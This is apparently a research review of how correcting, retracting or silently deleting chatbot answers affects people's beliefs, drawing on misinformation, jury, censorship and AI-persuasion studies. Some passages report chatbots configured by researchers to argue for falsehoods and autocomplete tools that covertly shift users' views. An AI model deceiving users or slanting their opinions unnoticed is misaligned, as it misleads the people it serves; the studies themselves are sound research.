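In their reply to Simmons, Chan and Albarracin estimated separately that corrections reduced the effect of misinformation by 0.39 standard deviations and left 0.34 behind. Both figures were clearly different from zero. By these estimates, corrections undid about 53% of the effect (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.34)), though the uncertainty allows anything from about a third to four fifths. Simmons analysed the same data with a slightly different statistical model and got 0.48 and 0.39, which gives 55%. He warned against citing even these separate averages, because the studies behind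 them differ so much and some of their effects may be invalid. The percentage is therefore only a rough guide, but it is still a better summary than "corrections don't work".

Chan and Albarracin defended the combined average partly on the grounds that they use "debunking" to mean showing that a misconception is false, rather than merely reducing belief in it. By that standard, a correction that removes half of a claim's effect has not succeeded.

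Much of the remaining disagreement is about this definition. Butler and colleagues estimated that 35% of the 52 papers they checked had cited the meta-analysis as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same papers and accepted only six cases, or 12%. They excluded many others because they referred to "debunking" rather than "correction". One of these stated that debunking false information is "rarely effective at best". Most readers would take that to mean that corrections rarely help, which is not what the separate figures show.

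Hu, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, reran the original analysis and reproduced its main results, although one of their checks suggested less publication bias. The replication does not settle the dispute, because the objection was to combining the two effects, not to the calculations.

### The share undone in the warehouse experiment

Johnson and Seifert's second 1993 experiment has groups that can stand in for all three quantities in the formula. Participants who read the claim without a correction gave 4.32 answers that fitted the paint and gas story (L), and those who never read it gave 2.10 (N). For the correction alone, W is 4.14:

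U = (4.32 − 4.14) / (4.32 − 2.10) = 0.18 / 2.22 ≈ 0.08

For the correction with evidence of arson, W is 2.60, which gives U = 1.72 / 2.22 ≈ 0.77. Telling people only that the claim was false undid less than a tenth of its effect on their reasoning, but giving them another explanation as well undid about three quarters of it.

These estimates are rough because each group had only about 20 people. Based on the variation implied by the published statistics, U could plausibly lie between −0.4 and 0.4 for the correction alone, and between about 0.5 and 1.2 for the correction with evidence of arson. The result also depends on what the researchers counted. For direct mentions of paint and gas, U is −0.08 for the correction alone and 0.07 with the evidence of arson, so neither version made people noticeably less likely to mention paint or gas.

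The comparison groups are imperfect too. The participants who never read the claim did read about arson, which may have affected how often they blamed paint and gas. This hardly changes the estimate for the correction alone, since U would still be between 0.06 and 0.14 if N were anywhere between 1.3 and 3. The estimate of 0.77 is less secure because it measures the combined effect of the correction and the new evidence. No group read both the claim and the evidence of arson without a correction, so we can't tell whether the rags and drums would have drawn attention away from the closet even if Lucas had never corrected his first message.

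Applying either figure to a chatbot answer requires further assumptions. Johnson and Seifert's participants read the whole claim and knew they would be asked to recall the story. A chatbot user might have read only a dozen words before the answer disappeared, or read every word carefully because the question was about their own health. A chatbot user can also search for the answer elsewhere, whereas the participants could not check facts about a fictional fire. The participants also could not turn back to earlier pages, so the experiment leaves out one advantage of deletion, that it stops people from rereading the claim.

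The questions may have made the claim's influence look stronger than it was. Someone who writes that paint "could have caused the explosions" may not believe there was any paint. In the first 1993 experiment, about 65% of participants referred to the paint and gas at least once as though they had been there, but only 13% named them when asked directly what was responsible for the fire. Even people who had read no correction could blame the wiring for starting the fire and the paint for making it worse. A researcher studying a withdrawn chatbot answer would likewise get different results from asking users whether a claim was true than from asking them to solve a problem the claim seemed to explain.

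The figure of 0.08 also comes from a claim that explained much of the rest of the story. A chatbot's wrong diagnosis of chest pain has a similar role. Deleting it leaves the user with unexplained pain, and they may return to the diagnosis for lack of another. But if a chatbot gives the wrong opening time for a museum, the user does not need it to explain anything else, so telling them it was wrong would probably undo much more of the harm.

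## How the timing and wording of a correction change its effect

Developers who withdraw an answer can choose when to tell the user something was wrong with it and how much to explain. Experiments on fake headlines and common myths suggest that a correction often works better after people have read a claim than before. They also suggest that much of the benefit fades within weeks, and that an early correction can fail if it explains too little.

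### Before, during or after reading

*Timing matters when correcting fake news* (Brashier, Pennycook and colleagues, 2021) tested a simple correction, the word "true" or "false" shown with a headline. In two nearly identical experiments, 2,683 participants read 18 real and 18 fabricated headlines from social media and rated the accuracy of each from 1 to 4. Some saw the tag just before the headline, some alongside it, and some just after rating it. A control group saw no tags. A week later, everyone rated the same headlines again without tags. The table compares each group's second ratings with those of the control group.

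| When the tag appeared | Headlines misclassified | Rated accuracy of false headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Before reading | 6.6% more in one experiment, 5.7% fewer in the other | 0.04 points higher (not significant) |
| During reading | 8.6% fewer | 0.08 points lower |
| After reading | 25.3% fewer | 0.12 points lower |

The 25.3% figure overstates how well tags shown after reading worked on false headlines, because it also counts mistakes about real headlines, which these tags were especially good at helping people recognise. For false headlines alone, tags shown after reading lowered ratings by only about an eighth of a point, not significantly more than tags shown during reading.

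Brashier and colleagues think late tags work as feedback. Someone who rates a headline as accurate and then sees the word "false" learns that they made a mistake, and people tend to remember corrections of their own mistakes, especially when they felt confident. Learning that a hesitant guess was right is also surprising, which may explain why late tags helped so much with real headlines. People who see the tag first have no judgement of their own to compare it with, and may ignore the headline.

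Brashier and colleagues conclude from this result that false beliefs persist because people store both the claim and the correction, and the correction then fades. If the main problem were that people refuse to give up beliefs they have formed, a warning before reading should work best, because they would have nothing to give up, but the result was the opposite.

These findings don't justify showing people a false answer so that they can learn from the correction. Every group read every headline, including the group that saw the word "false" first, so the experiment compares different times for correcting a claim that people read anyway. It has no group that never saw the headlines, so it cannot show how much of the harm any of the tags undid. Brashier and colleagues write that people would ideally not see misinformation at all, since a single exposure to a fake headline makes it seem truer.

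The advantage of late tags may also be smaller outside the experiment. Participants had to judge every headline, and Brashier and colleagues suspect that people who scroll without thinking form weaker impressions for a tag to correct. A chatbot user who has read 11 words when the answer disappears may not have formed an opinion of it. Developers can still delete the text immediately, to limit how much the user reads, and wait to explain the problem until the user has noticed that the answer is gone.

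A 2018 meta-analysis by Nathan Walter and Sheila Murphy, *How to unring the bell*, also found that corrections had a larger effect when they came after the false claim. These rebuttals had an average effect of r = 0.38 (about 0.82 standard deviations), compared with r = 0.16 (about 0.32 standard deviations) for forewarnings, which come before the claim. But the averages come from different studies, so something other than timing may explain part of the gap. The same problem can arise within a single experiment. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* reports a slight advantage for later corrections on some measures in four EU countries, but the earlier and later messages also differed in content.

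### How quickly corrections fade

Most researchers measure belief immediately after correcting it, but Swire-Thompson and colleagues followed 612 Americans for a month. Participants first rated how strongly they believed 16 myths and 16 facts, from 0 to 10. About two thirds of them then read a text on each statement. For a myth, the text repeated the claim, labelled it false, cited a reputable source and explained in about 57 words why it was wrong. These participants believed 12% of the myths immediately afterwards and 27% a month later.

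The researchers call this return of a corrected belief "belief regression" and measure it as follows:

b = (d − i) / (p − i)

Here p is a person's belief before the correction, i is their belief immediately after it, and d is their belief after the delay. If a correction lowers someone's belief from 6 to 2 and the belief rises back to 4 a month later, b is 0.5, meaning half the improvement is gone. For a subset of eight myths that participants were initially unsure about, b averaged 0.49.

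Participants also said whether they remembered the researchers presenting each statement as true or false. Among those who remembered less after a month, beliefs had returned further toward their earlier level, with a correlation of 0.58. Because neither measure was perfectly reliable, the researchers calculated that even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of only 0.72. They divided 0.58 by 0.72 and squared the result to estimate that memory explained about 66% of the variance between people in how far their beliefs returned. Without this adjustment, the figure would be 34%.

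People can believe a corrected myth because they reject the correction or because they have forgotten it. Participants remembered that the researchers had called a myth false but believed it anyway in 7% of cases immediately after the correction and 6% a month later. Over that month, the share of cases in which they believed a myth and thought the researchers had called it true rose from 4% to 16%. This is good evidence that forgetting matters, although some participants may have gone back to believing a myth first and then assumed that the researchers had confirmed it.

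Other evidence suggests that corrections can fade even faster. *Time is the fire in which message effects burn* (Chae, Groeling and Song, 2026) reports two experiments with 6,983 people in which the effects of fact-checks largely disappeared within two weeks, though simple reminders about accuracy made them last longer. *Lessons learned extend the power of a fact check with accuracy prompts*, from Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health, describes reminders that asked people to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate, without showing the full fact-check again. Fact-checks weakened after about five to seven days, but people who received reminders were more likely to hold on to the correction for up to two weeks.

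*Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary by Song's research group, suggests that a correction stops being "top of mind", though people do not necessarily forget it. That differs from the account by Swire-Thompson and colleagues, whose participants often gave the wrong answer when asked directly what they had been told. Reminders could help in either case, by reviving a fading memory or by prompting people to use one they still have.

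Repeating a correction may help too. In a master's thesis at Purdue University, *Will Spacing Retractions Modulate the Continued Influence Effect?*, Arreola found that two retractions in a news story reduced reliance on a false claim no more than one did, but three reduced it more than one. It made no difference whether the three came together or at intervals.

These results are a reason to keep a correction in the conversation, where the user will see it again on returning to the subject. A notice that vanishes after a few seconds works only if the user remembers it. However, people may come across a common myth many times, while a user may never again see a claim that a chatbot invented for them. They could then forget both the claim and its correction, and nobody knows which they would forget first.

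### How much to explain

*The Role of Familiarity in Correcting Inaccurate Information* (Swire, Ecker and Lewandowsky, 2017) compared brief and detailed explanations of why a statement was true or false. For example, a brief retraction would say only that Mozart's music doesn't make babies cleverer. A detailed one might add that the original study tested no infants and did not measure IQ, and that a popular book misrepresented the science. Detailed explanations changed beliefs for longer. One likely reason is that they give people more to remember, so people can still work out that a claim was false after forgetting that it was labelled false.

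An explanation can also give people a reason to believe the correction. Swire-Thompson and colleagues describe a 2020 experiment by O'Rear and Radvansky in which participants read that the passengers in a minibus accident were elderly, and later that they were not. Over 40% of those who remembered the correction did not believe it, and these disbelieving participants relied on the original claim about as often as people who had never read a correction.

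The evidence that detailed corrections work better is mixed. In *You're Definitely Wrong, Maybe* (2021), 2,228 people who had said they would share a false story received corrections that were either direct or hedged, and either simple or detailed. The style had minimal effect. *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases* notes that in the 2017 meta-analysis *Debunking*, more detailed corrections were associated with more lingering influence from the false claim. The detail may not have caused this, since researchers may have written longer corrections for the claims that were hardest to dislodge.

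Very short corrections have not worked well. *The small effects of short user corrections on misinformation* describes an experiment with 3,000 people in which brief replies from other social media users slightly reduced belief in false claims in Brazil and India, though often not significantly. The effects were even smaller in the United Kingdom. Tone seems to matter less than length. According to *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, uncivil, neutral and affirming corrections worked equally well.

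Making a correction easier to remember does not necessarily stop it from fading. In *Active Engagement with Graphs Improves the Long-Term Efficacy of Fact-Checks*, Spearing, Swire-Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared fact-checks with and without graphs in 471 people, with one group tested after a week and another after four weeks. Engaging with the graphs improved the long-term effect of the fact-checks but did not reduce belief regression, the drift back toward what people believed before the correction.

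A correction also has to identify what was wrong, which usually means repeating the false claim and making it more familiar. In an unpublished 2007 study often cited as a warning against this, people read a flyer listing myths and facts about flu vaccines, and half an hour later they mistook 15% of the myths for facts. But Swire and colleagues point out that no comparison with people who never saw the flyer is available for that figure, so the flyer may not have made anyone more likely to believe the myths. Brashier and colleagues cite later research that favours restating a myth when retracting it.

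Identifying the error matters more once an application has deleted the text. A message that "part of this answer was inaccurate" is of little use to someone who can no longer see the answer and doesn't know which part was wrong. The notice could name only the subject, such as the dose, and let the user open the full correction, to avoid introducing the claim to users who had not reached it.

### The case for correcting people afterwards

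*Debriefing works*, a 2023 study by Ciara Greene and Gillian Murphy, provides the strongest evidence that a late correction can work. In May 2020, they showed readers of an Irish news website four true stories about COVID-19 and two invented ones drawn at random from a set of four. One of the invented stories claimed that the programmers of Ireland's contact-tracing app had worked for Cambridge Analytica, a company notorious for misusing personal data. After participants rated how truthful the stories were, the researchers debriefed them.

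A week later, 1,547 participants rated all four invented stories, two of which were new to them. They believed the debriefed stories slightly less than the new ones, rating them 18.9 on average, compared with 22.1, on a scale from 0 to 100. Greene and Murphy left no group uncorrected, so the exact share undone is unknown, but on these figures, if the stories had raised belief at all, debriefing more than reversed the increase.

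The debriefing also seems to have removed the effect on what people planned to do. In the original study, people who falsely remembered an invented event were more likely to intend some of the behaviours the story encouraged, but a week later that link was gone. People who had seen a story claiming that coffee protected against severe COVID-19 were slightly less likely than those who had not to plan on drinking more coffee.

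Memory was harder to correct. Participants who had already seen an invented story were more likely to say they remembered the event from outside the study. For a story about a leaked report on vaccine complications, 7.1% of those who had seen it before reported such a memory, compared with 2.1% of those who had not. Many participants said they remembered an event but no longer believed it had happened. At the end of the follow-up, after another debriefing, 22% still believed the story about the app.

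The conditions were unusually favourable for a correction. Participants had volunteered their email addresses, and the follow-up came from the same researchers, which would have reminded them that some stories were fake. The researchers had also debriefed them thoroughly. They showed each invented story again, said they had made it up, gave accurate information on the subject, and explained the purpose of the study and how easily people form false memories. Silent deletion does none of this. Even a developer who wanted to copy the debriefing would struggle to tell users with the same certainty that an answer was false, because Greene and Murphy had written the false stories themselves, whereas a safety check may only have found that an answer was probably wrong.

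A less thorough debriefing can leave much of the harm in place. Clayton, Porter and colleagues (2024), in *Improving debriefing practices for participants in social science experiments*, repeated an earlier experiment on COVID-19 misinformation with all three of the groups needed to estimate the share undone. Vaccine hesitancy was 14.3 percentage points higher among people who had just seen the misinformation than among those who saw unrelated content. Among people who had also received a standard debriefing, it was still 8.4 points higher:

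U = (14.3 − 8.4) / 14.3 ≈ 0.41

The difference between the two misinformation groups was not statistically significant, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 0.9. Standard debriefings worked better on harmless myths, such as the idea that toilets flush in opposite directions in the two hemispheres.

Clayton and colleagues then tried to improve the procedure. Debriefing people sooner helped Democrats but did not work for the sample as a whole. An early debriefing did work when it included a full fact-check and a box participants had to tick to confirm they had seen false information. In two experiments with a total of 4,772 people, this version raised the accuracy of beliefs by more than two points on a seven-point scale, while the standard debriefing had no discernible effect. The researchers did not test the parts separately, so the fact-check may account for most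 of the improvement. Some participants may also have given the accurate answer because they had just ticked a box agreeing with it, and the researchers call for studies of whether the change is sincere and lasting.

### What silent deletion tells the reader

No experiment seems to have isolated the effect of silently deleting a chatbot's answer. Sen and Lee studied a similar setting, in which participants read a chatbot's mistake, but all of them then received an explicit correction. Estimates for silent deletion have to come from research on other ways of retracting information.

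Retracting an AI output is comparable to a judge telling jurors to disregard evidence they have heard. Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 48 studies with 8,474 participants and found that this instruction does not eliminate the evidence's effect on verdicts. Jurors may comply more if the judge gives a reason. Silent deletion is weaker than the judge's instruction, because nobody tells the user to disregard what they read.

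Readers may still draw their own conclusions from a deletion, so the same deletion can lower one reader's belief in a claim and raise another's. Suppose a user thinks a claim has a 60% chance of being true when the answer disappears. If the user believes that the product deletes false answers twice as often as true ones, the deletion should lower that probability to 43%. If the user believes that it deletes true answers twice as often as false ones, perhaps because they embarrass a government, the probability should rise to 75%, which makes the share undone negative.

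Research suggests that liberals and conservatives interpret censorship differently. Kara-Yakoubian (2024), in *Forbidden knowledge claims polarize beliefs and critical thinking across political lines*, describes experiments by Victoria Parker and colleagues on COVID-19 claims. When 390 Americans were asked to imagine that such a claim had been censored, liberals tended to conclude that it was false or harmful, while conservatives tended to conclude that powerful people were hiding something valuable. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, liberals found headlines less believable when they were worded as forbidden, but conservatives' belief stayed high. All the claims appealed more to conservatives, so the pattern might differ for claims that liberals favour.

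### Curiosity about removed text

Removing information can also make people want it more. In *The Effects of Censorship on Attitude Change*, Worchel, Arnold and Baker (1975) told students that they would hear a recorded speech, then said they could not hear it because a campus group had objected. One speech argued that police should never be allowed on university campuses, a position most students opposed. The other favoured mixed dormitories, which most supported. The supposed censor was either the YM-YWCA, which students liked, or the John Birch Society, a right-wing group they disliked. Some students also heard that the censor had spent two years studying the issue.

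In seven of the eight combinations, censorship made students more eager to hear the speech and more inclined to agree with it. On a scale from 1 (agree) to 21 (disagree), students who expected to hear the speech about police gave its position an average of 16.4. After most forms of censorship, the average was between 11 and 12.4, even though nobody had heard the speech. In the eighth combination, the YM-YWCA, presented as an expert, censored the speech that students disagreed with, and they became less eager to hear it and did not move towards its position.

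Worchel and colleagues explain the general pattern by reactance, the urge to reclaim a freedom someone has taken away. The exception suggests that people may accept a deletion by a source they like and consider expert, at least if they already disliked the message. This exception would not apply to a user who had come to believe a chatbot's false claim.

Students in this experiment lost the whole speech, whereas a chatbot user has often read part of the answer. Clark (1994), in *The role of censorship in minority influence*, found that censoring a third of a persuasive argument against a majority's view did not significantly increase the argument's influence. Partial removal may therefore provoke less reactance, though one non-significant result is weak evidence.

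A test of silent deletion could borrow its design from research on juries. *Can jurors disregard inadmissible evidence* describes a mock murder trial with four groups. One group never encountered the inadmissible evidence, a second encountered it without any objection, a third also heard the judge's standard instruction to disregard it, and a fourth received further help in disregarding it. The extra help worked better than the instruction alone. For chatbots, researchers could compare people who never see a false answer with people who see one that stays on screen, is deleted silently, or is deleted with an explanation. A week later, they could ask everyone about the claim and then debrief them.

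Such a study should also record what people do after an answer is retracted. Worchel's students had no way to hear the speech, but a chatbot user can search for the missing answer or ask the same question again. If the second answer repeats the false claim and passes the check, the user has read the claim twice and may think it is true because the second answer wasn't retracted.

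## What happens when the source being corrected is an AI

A user whose chatbot answer disappears may ask again, and then has to decide how much to trust the next answer. The experiments on news stories and headlines provide little evidence about that decision, because participants had no reason to consult the mistaken source again. Unlike news stories and headlines, chatbots also argue with people and write part of what their users later say.

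Researchers have begun to test whether corrections work the same way when the source is an AI. The experiments below that come closest to testing retraction corrected people after they had read an answer, but none deleted the answer. Others warned people beforehand, or measured only how trust changes after repeated mistakes.

The experiment most like the earlier ones used a misleading article written by AI (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025, *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking*). It compared an advance warning meant to lower trust in AI-generated information with a simple disclaimer and with a correction after reading. The warning alone did not reduce the article's influence on people's reasoning, but it made the later correction more effective, and the two together eliminated the influence. False text from an AI can therefore be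 corrected, at least when the correction addresses its content.

Warnings that don't address the content work less well. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed studies of how people handle AI errors and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one of these studies, a notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail were more promising.

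### Advisers that are always wrong

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested whether people notice that a chatbot keeps misleading them. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot for up to five minutes each. The researchers told the chatbot which answer to defend. In the first four conversations, it defended the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the group. In the fifth, it disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded how many participants switched to its answer.

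In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation, while the 128 students in the second got no such feedback. Both experiments ended with a question the participant had been unsure about. A third, with 420 students, assigned feedback at random and ended with the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The table shows how many participants switched to the chatbot's answer in the fifth conversation.

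| Fifth question | Feedback | Chatbot always right until then | Chatbot always wrong until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant unsure | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Participant unsure | No | 90% | 89% |
| Participant right and confident | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| Participant right and confident | No | 38% | 48% |

Without feedback, a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row was about as persuasive as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38% and 48% was not statistically significant). Participants trusted the chatbot from the start, even though they had been told in the instructions that it might not always be correct, and lost that trust only when they saw that it was wrong.

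Silent deletion lies between feedback and no feedback, because the user gets a hint of a problem but not the right answer. The students without feedback rated the always-wrong chatbot as making more incorrect statements than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), yet were just as likely to adopt its next answer. If a deletion produces only this kind of vague suspicion, it may do little to protect the user from the next wrong answer.

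Giving participants the right answer helped, but only partly. After seeing the chatbot proved wrong four times, 61% still switched to its answer on a question they were unsure about, compared with the roughly 40% Jones and colleagues would expect by chance. The feedback also didn't include the reason the chatbot was wrong. Participants thought it about equally likely that the chatbot had made mistakes and that someone had instructed it to mislead them, when in fact it had been instructed to. A notice that gives the reason would provide information that the right answer alone doesn't.

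Users who know little about a subject also have trouble guessing why an answer disappeared. Jones and colleagues pooled their experiments and estimated that, among people who were 50% confident in their own answer, the chatbot was only about one percentage point more persuasive when arguing for the truth than for a falsehood. Among people who were 90% confident, the gap was about 17 points. People often consult chatbots about things they don't know, so many will be closer to the 50% group.

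A fourth experiment compared chatbots with human advisers, and all participants received feedback. They ended up agreeing with the chatbot in 83% of conversations and with the human in 65%. A chatbot's record also mattered more than a human's. In the last conversation, 90% of participants switched to the answer of a chatbot that had always been right, compared with 55% for one that had been right half the time. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, not a significant difference. Visible errors therefore seem to reduce trust in a chatbot more than trust in a person, which gives companies a commercial reason to delete answers without explaining why.

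In these experiments, nobody deleted or corrected the chatbot's answer before participants made their choice, so the results concern trust in the next answer, not how much a correction reduces a false belief. The chatbot was also set up to persuade people of falsehoods, with arguments prepared for that purpose. An ordinary chatbot is usually right and makes mistakes by accident, so its users have better reason to trust it and fewer chances to learn when they shouldn't.

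### When a chatbot corrects itself

A chatbot may lose less trust after an explained correction if it delivers the correction itself. In the experiment by Sen and Lee, participants made small talk with a friendly chatbot called Drew, which told them something false about health, for example that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, they received a correction from Drew, from an expert chatbot called Dr. Kerry or from a web page. The table gives the average fall in belief in the claim and the average ratings of Drew, all on seven-point scales.

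| Who corrected the mistake | Fall in belief | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 2.79 | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Dr. Kerry | 3.00 | 4.79 | 4.72 |
| Web page | 2.61 | 4.76 | 4.78 |

The differences in belief are not significant. The differences in trust are, and they amount to about 0.6 standard deviations.

The result for belief is surprising given the research on human sources. Walter and Tukachinsky's meta-analysis found that corrections worked better when they came from the source of the original claim. The two findings may still be compatible. Judging by the published statistics, Sen and Lee analysed only about 34 people per group, too few to detect a modest advantage. Their corrections were also detailed and presented evidence, so the source of the correction may have made little further difference.

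The messenger may have mattered for some people. Among participants whom Drew corrected, those who had disclosed more about themselves in the small talk changed their belief more (a correlation of 0.38). With the other two messengers, the correlation was close to zero. Each group had a few dozen people, so the result needs repeating.

Participants in Sen and Lee's study trusted the chatbot, Drew, more after it corrected itself than after someone else corrected it. But they all saw a mistake and a correction, and they rated Drew only at the end, so the study doesn't show whether trust was as high as it would have been without the mistake. The results therefore don't quite support Sen and Lee's conclusion that self-correction repaired the error without damaging the chatbot's credibility.

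The starting level of belief is also uncertain. The false statements were common misconceptions that some participants probably already held, so part of the fall in belief may have come from correcting errors that Drew had not caused.

The experiment still gives developers a reason to let the chatbot say it was wrong, instead of showing only a label from a separate filter. Some participants in the other two groups reacted badly to the correction, and one decided that Drew had been "super friendly" to cover up its lies.

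That trust may not be warranted. One participant took the self-correction as a sign that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong", but the researchers had planned both the mistake and the correction, and Drew had learned nothing. A commercial chatbot that apologises for one error may be just as likely to make another. Users who trust it as much as before are like the students in Jones and colleagues' study who received no feedback and went on believing a chatbot that was always wrong.

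People may also accept an AI's corrections without getting better at spotting errors that nobody corrects. In a small study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026), 67 people judged over a month whether news items were real, partly with a chatbot that argued for the right answer. The chatbot improved their accuracy by 21% on average while they were using it, but by the fourth week their accuracy without help on new items was 15.3% lower than at the start.

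### Videos that people knew were fake

Telling people that a source is fake does not necessarily stop them from using it. For *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) made a deepfake (an AI-manipulated video of something that never happened) in which a fictional local official called John Carter appeared to admit taking a bribe. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the video had been identified as a deepfake. Others watched a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. All participants then rated Carter's guilt from −3 (definitely not guilty) to 3 (definitely guilty).

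The second of their three experiments, with 275 participants, has the groups needed to calculate a ratio like the share undone. Guilt ratings averaged 2.14 among people who saw the deepfake without a warning, 0.62 among those who saw the specific warning first, and −0.29 among those who could not hear the confession:

(2.14 − 0.62) / (2.14 − (−0.29)) = 1.52 / 2.43 ≈ 0.63

The share of people who thought Carter guilty and cited the video as a reason was 86.5%, 47.1% and 10.4% in the same groups, which gives 0.52. The warning removed between half and two thirds of the video's influence, though these figures are rough because each group had only 34 to 48 people. The warning came before the video, so the figures measure harm prevented rather than harm undone, and a notice after the video might work better or worse.

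Many participants believed the warning but still relied on the confession. In the first experiment, 52 of the 75 people who saw the warning agreed that the video was a deepfake, yet 28 of those 52 still judged Carter guilty because of the confession. In the third experiment, a vegan influencer appeared to confess to eating meat, and half of those who knew the video was fake still relied on it.

Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that the set-up may have exaggerated this. Carter was a fictional character, and his confession was also fake within the story. Some participants may have treated the confession as part of the plot, just as film viewers can believe a character is guilty while knowing the film is made up. The participants' written explanations showed no sign of this confusion, but the researchers cannot rule it out.

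Later experiments with far more people also found that a warning only partly worked. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, each with 1,250 people, that used a video of a fake witness accusing a politician of a hit-and-run. A warning made people less likely to think the politician guilty, but still more likely to think so than people who had read about the crash without seeing the video. Even when the researchers also introduced the witness as a publicity seeker with fraud convictions, about half the video's effect remained. They suggest this was because participants had no idea who was driving without the accusation, which is the same explanation Johnson and Seifert gave for the warehouse fire.

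Warnings can also reduce people's trust in genuine material. Clark and Lewandowsky showed some participants a real recording of an actor playing Carter and told them it was a deepfake. Of these participants, 66% relied on the recording to judge him guilty, compared with 90% of those who saw it without a warning. Safety checks can wrongly flag true answers, so withdrawing one with an explanation could persuade some users that it was false.

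### Persuasion with no false claim to retract

A correction notice can identify a false claim, such as a forged confession or a wrong statement about spinach. But a chatbot can also change people's opinions using only true statements, by choosing which ones to mention or by calling a tax cut "relief" instead of "lost revenue". Such an answer contains no error for a notice to identify.

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some of them used a writing assistant that suggested the next words as they typed, which the researchers had configured to favour one side. According to 500 independent judges, the assistant affected the opinions in the posts. It also shifted the writers' own opinions in a survey afterwards.

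Suppose someone types "Social media helps people" and the assistant adds "stay in touch with distant relatives". The user accepts the words and writes two more sentences about a grandmother abroad. If the product later withdrew its suggestion, the sentences about the grandmother would still be in the post, and whatever the user might have thought of instead would still be missing. *Reactive Writers* (2026) describes how people who write with an opinionated assistant draw less on their own memory for ideas and spend more of their effort judging and developing the AI's. A correction therefore can't list everything the assistant influenced, because part of that influence is on thoughts the writer never had.

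Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether an explanation could reverse a shift in attitudes caused by biased AI autocomplete suggestions. More than 2,500 people took part in their research, according to Science News Explores' *Sneaky*. They wrote about social issues with the suggestions, and their attitudes moved towards the AI's position. In the second experiment, neither a warning beforehand nor a debriefing afterwards reduced the shift, Williams-Ceci told PsyPost in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*.

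This study comes closest to testing the withdrawal of slanted text, although the researchers explained the bias and did not remove what people had written. Scientific American reports that participants tended not to think the suggestions were biased or to notice that their own views had changed. That may be why the debriefing failed. People need some idea of how much an influence changed their views, and in which direction, to correct for it, so those who noticed no change would see no reason to correct anything.

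The result contrasts with the conspiracy experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which a second AI conversation more than reversed the effect of a persuasive chatbot. This may be because that chatbot had made false claims that facts could rebut, but the thoroughness of the correction may matter as much as the kind of persuasion. Mor Naaman, who worked on the autocomplete study, describes telling participants to be careful because the AI was biased, which is much less thorough than a conversation full of counterarguments. A debriefing that supplied the arguments the assistant had left out would help separate the two explanations.

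Some warnings about bias do work. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* describes an experiment with 2,144 Americans in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions. It persuaded them less if they had first read that its training data favoured the opposing party's sources. They knew which way the supposed bias ran and could see the chatbot arguing with them. The researchers had told ChatGPT to remain truthful and defend the consensus among economists, so the warning also made people less likely to give up their misconceptions.

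The wording of a warning can also matter. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran medical-themed experiments in which they presented an AI adviser's error rate as either its accuracy or its risk of error. People who read about the risk followed fewer of the AI's wrong suggestions and picked up less of its bias. Like the warning about ChatGPT's politics, this information was about what to expect from the AI, so the experiments do not show that a notice can reverse an influence that has already taken hold.

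People can keep making an AI's errors after they stop using it. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, participants classified medical images with help from an AI that made systematic errors, and they made the same kind of error when they later worked without it. Retracting the earlier recommendations would not have helped much, because participants had learned a pattern from them and were applying it to new images.

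## What retraction notices and takedowns do to reuse

A user who pastes a chatbot's answer into a report creates a copy that the chatbot's developer can't delete. Most chats are private, so researchers can't easily observe how often people keep using such copies. Reuse of scientific papers is much easier to track. When a journal retracts a paper, it announces that readers cannot rely on the findings, and later citations show whether other researchers still use it.

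### How news of a retraction travels

*Communication of Retractions, Removals, and Expressions of Concern (CREC)* (2024), from NISO, a US organisation that sets standards for publishers and libraries, describes how researchers should learn of a retraction. The journal publishes a notice, ideally with the reason, and links the notice and the paper to each other. It adds "RETRACTED:" to the paper's title and stamps the PDF. It also sends this information, in a form that software can read, to the databases where researchers look for papers. The databases should then show the label in search results and downloaded citations.

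A retracted paper normally stays readable but is marked as retracted. Under NISO's guideline, the text should be removed only in rare cases, such as a court order or a risk to someone's privacy, and even then the title, the authors and a record of the retraction should stay online. Silently deleting a chatbot's answer leaves no such record. NISO says in its description of a webinar on the guideline that people are more likely to keep citing content that a publisher has withdrawn "silently".

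Databases often fail to mark retracted papers as retracted. *Assessing the agreement in retraction indexing* combined the lists of retracted publications in four large databases, for a total of 49,924 items. All four listed only 3% of them as retracted, and the databases disagreed on 21%. *Analyzing the Consistency of Retraction Indexing* (Salami, McCumber and Schneider, 2024) extended the comparison to 11 sources and 85,392 items. It found low agreement even though it compared each database only on publications that database covered.

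A retraction label can also disappear when a researcher downloads citations. In a comment on Retraction Watch, a site that tracks retractions, one reader described downloading the details of 47 retracted papers in bulk. The only sign of the retractions was in the article-type field, and the reader's reference software did not raise its usual alert.

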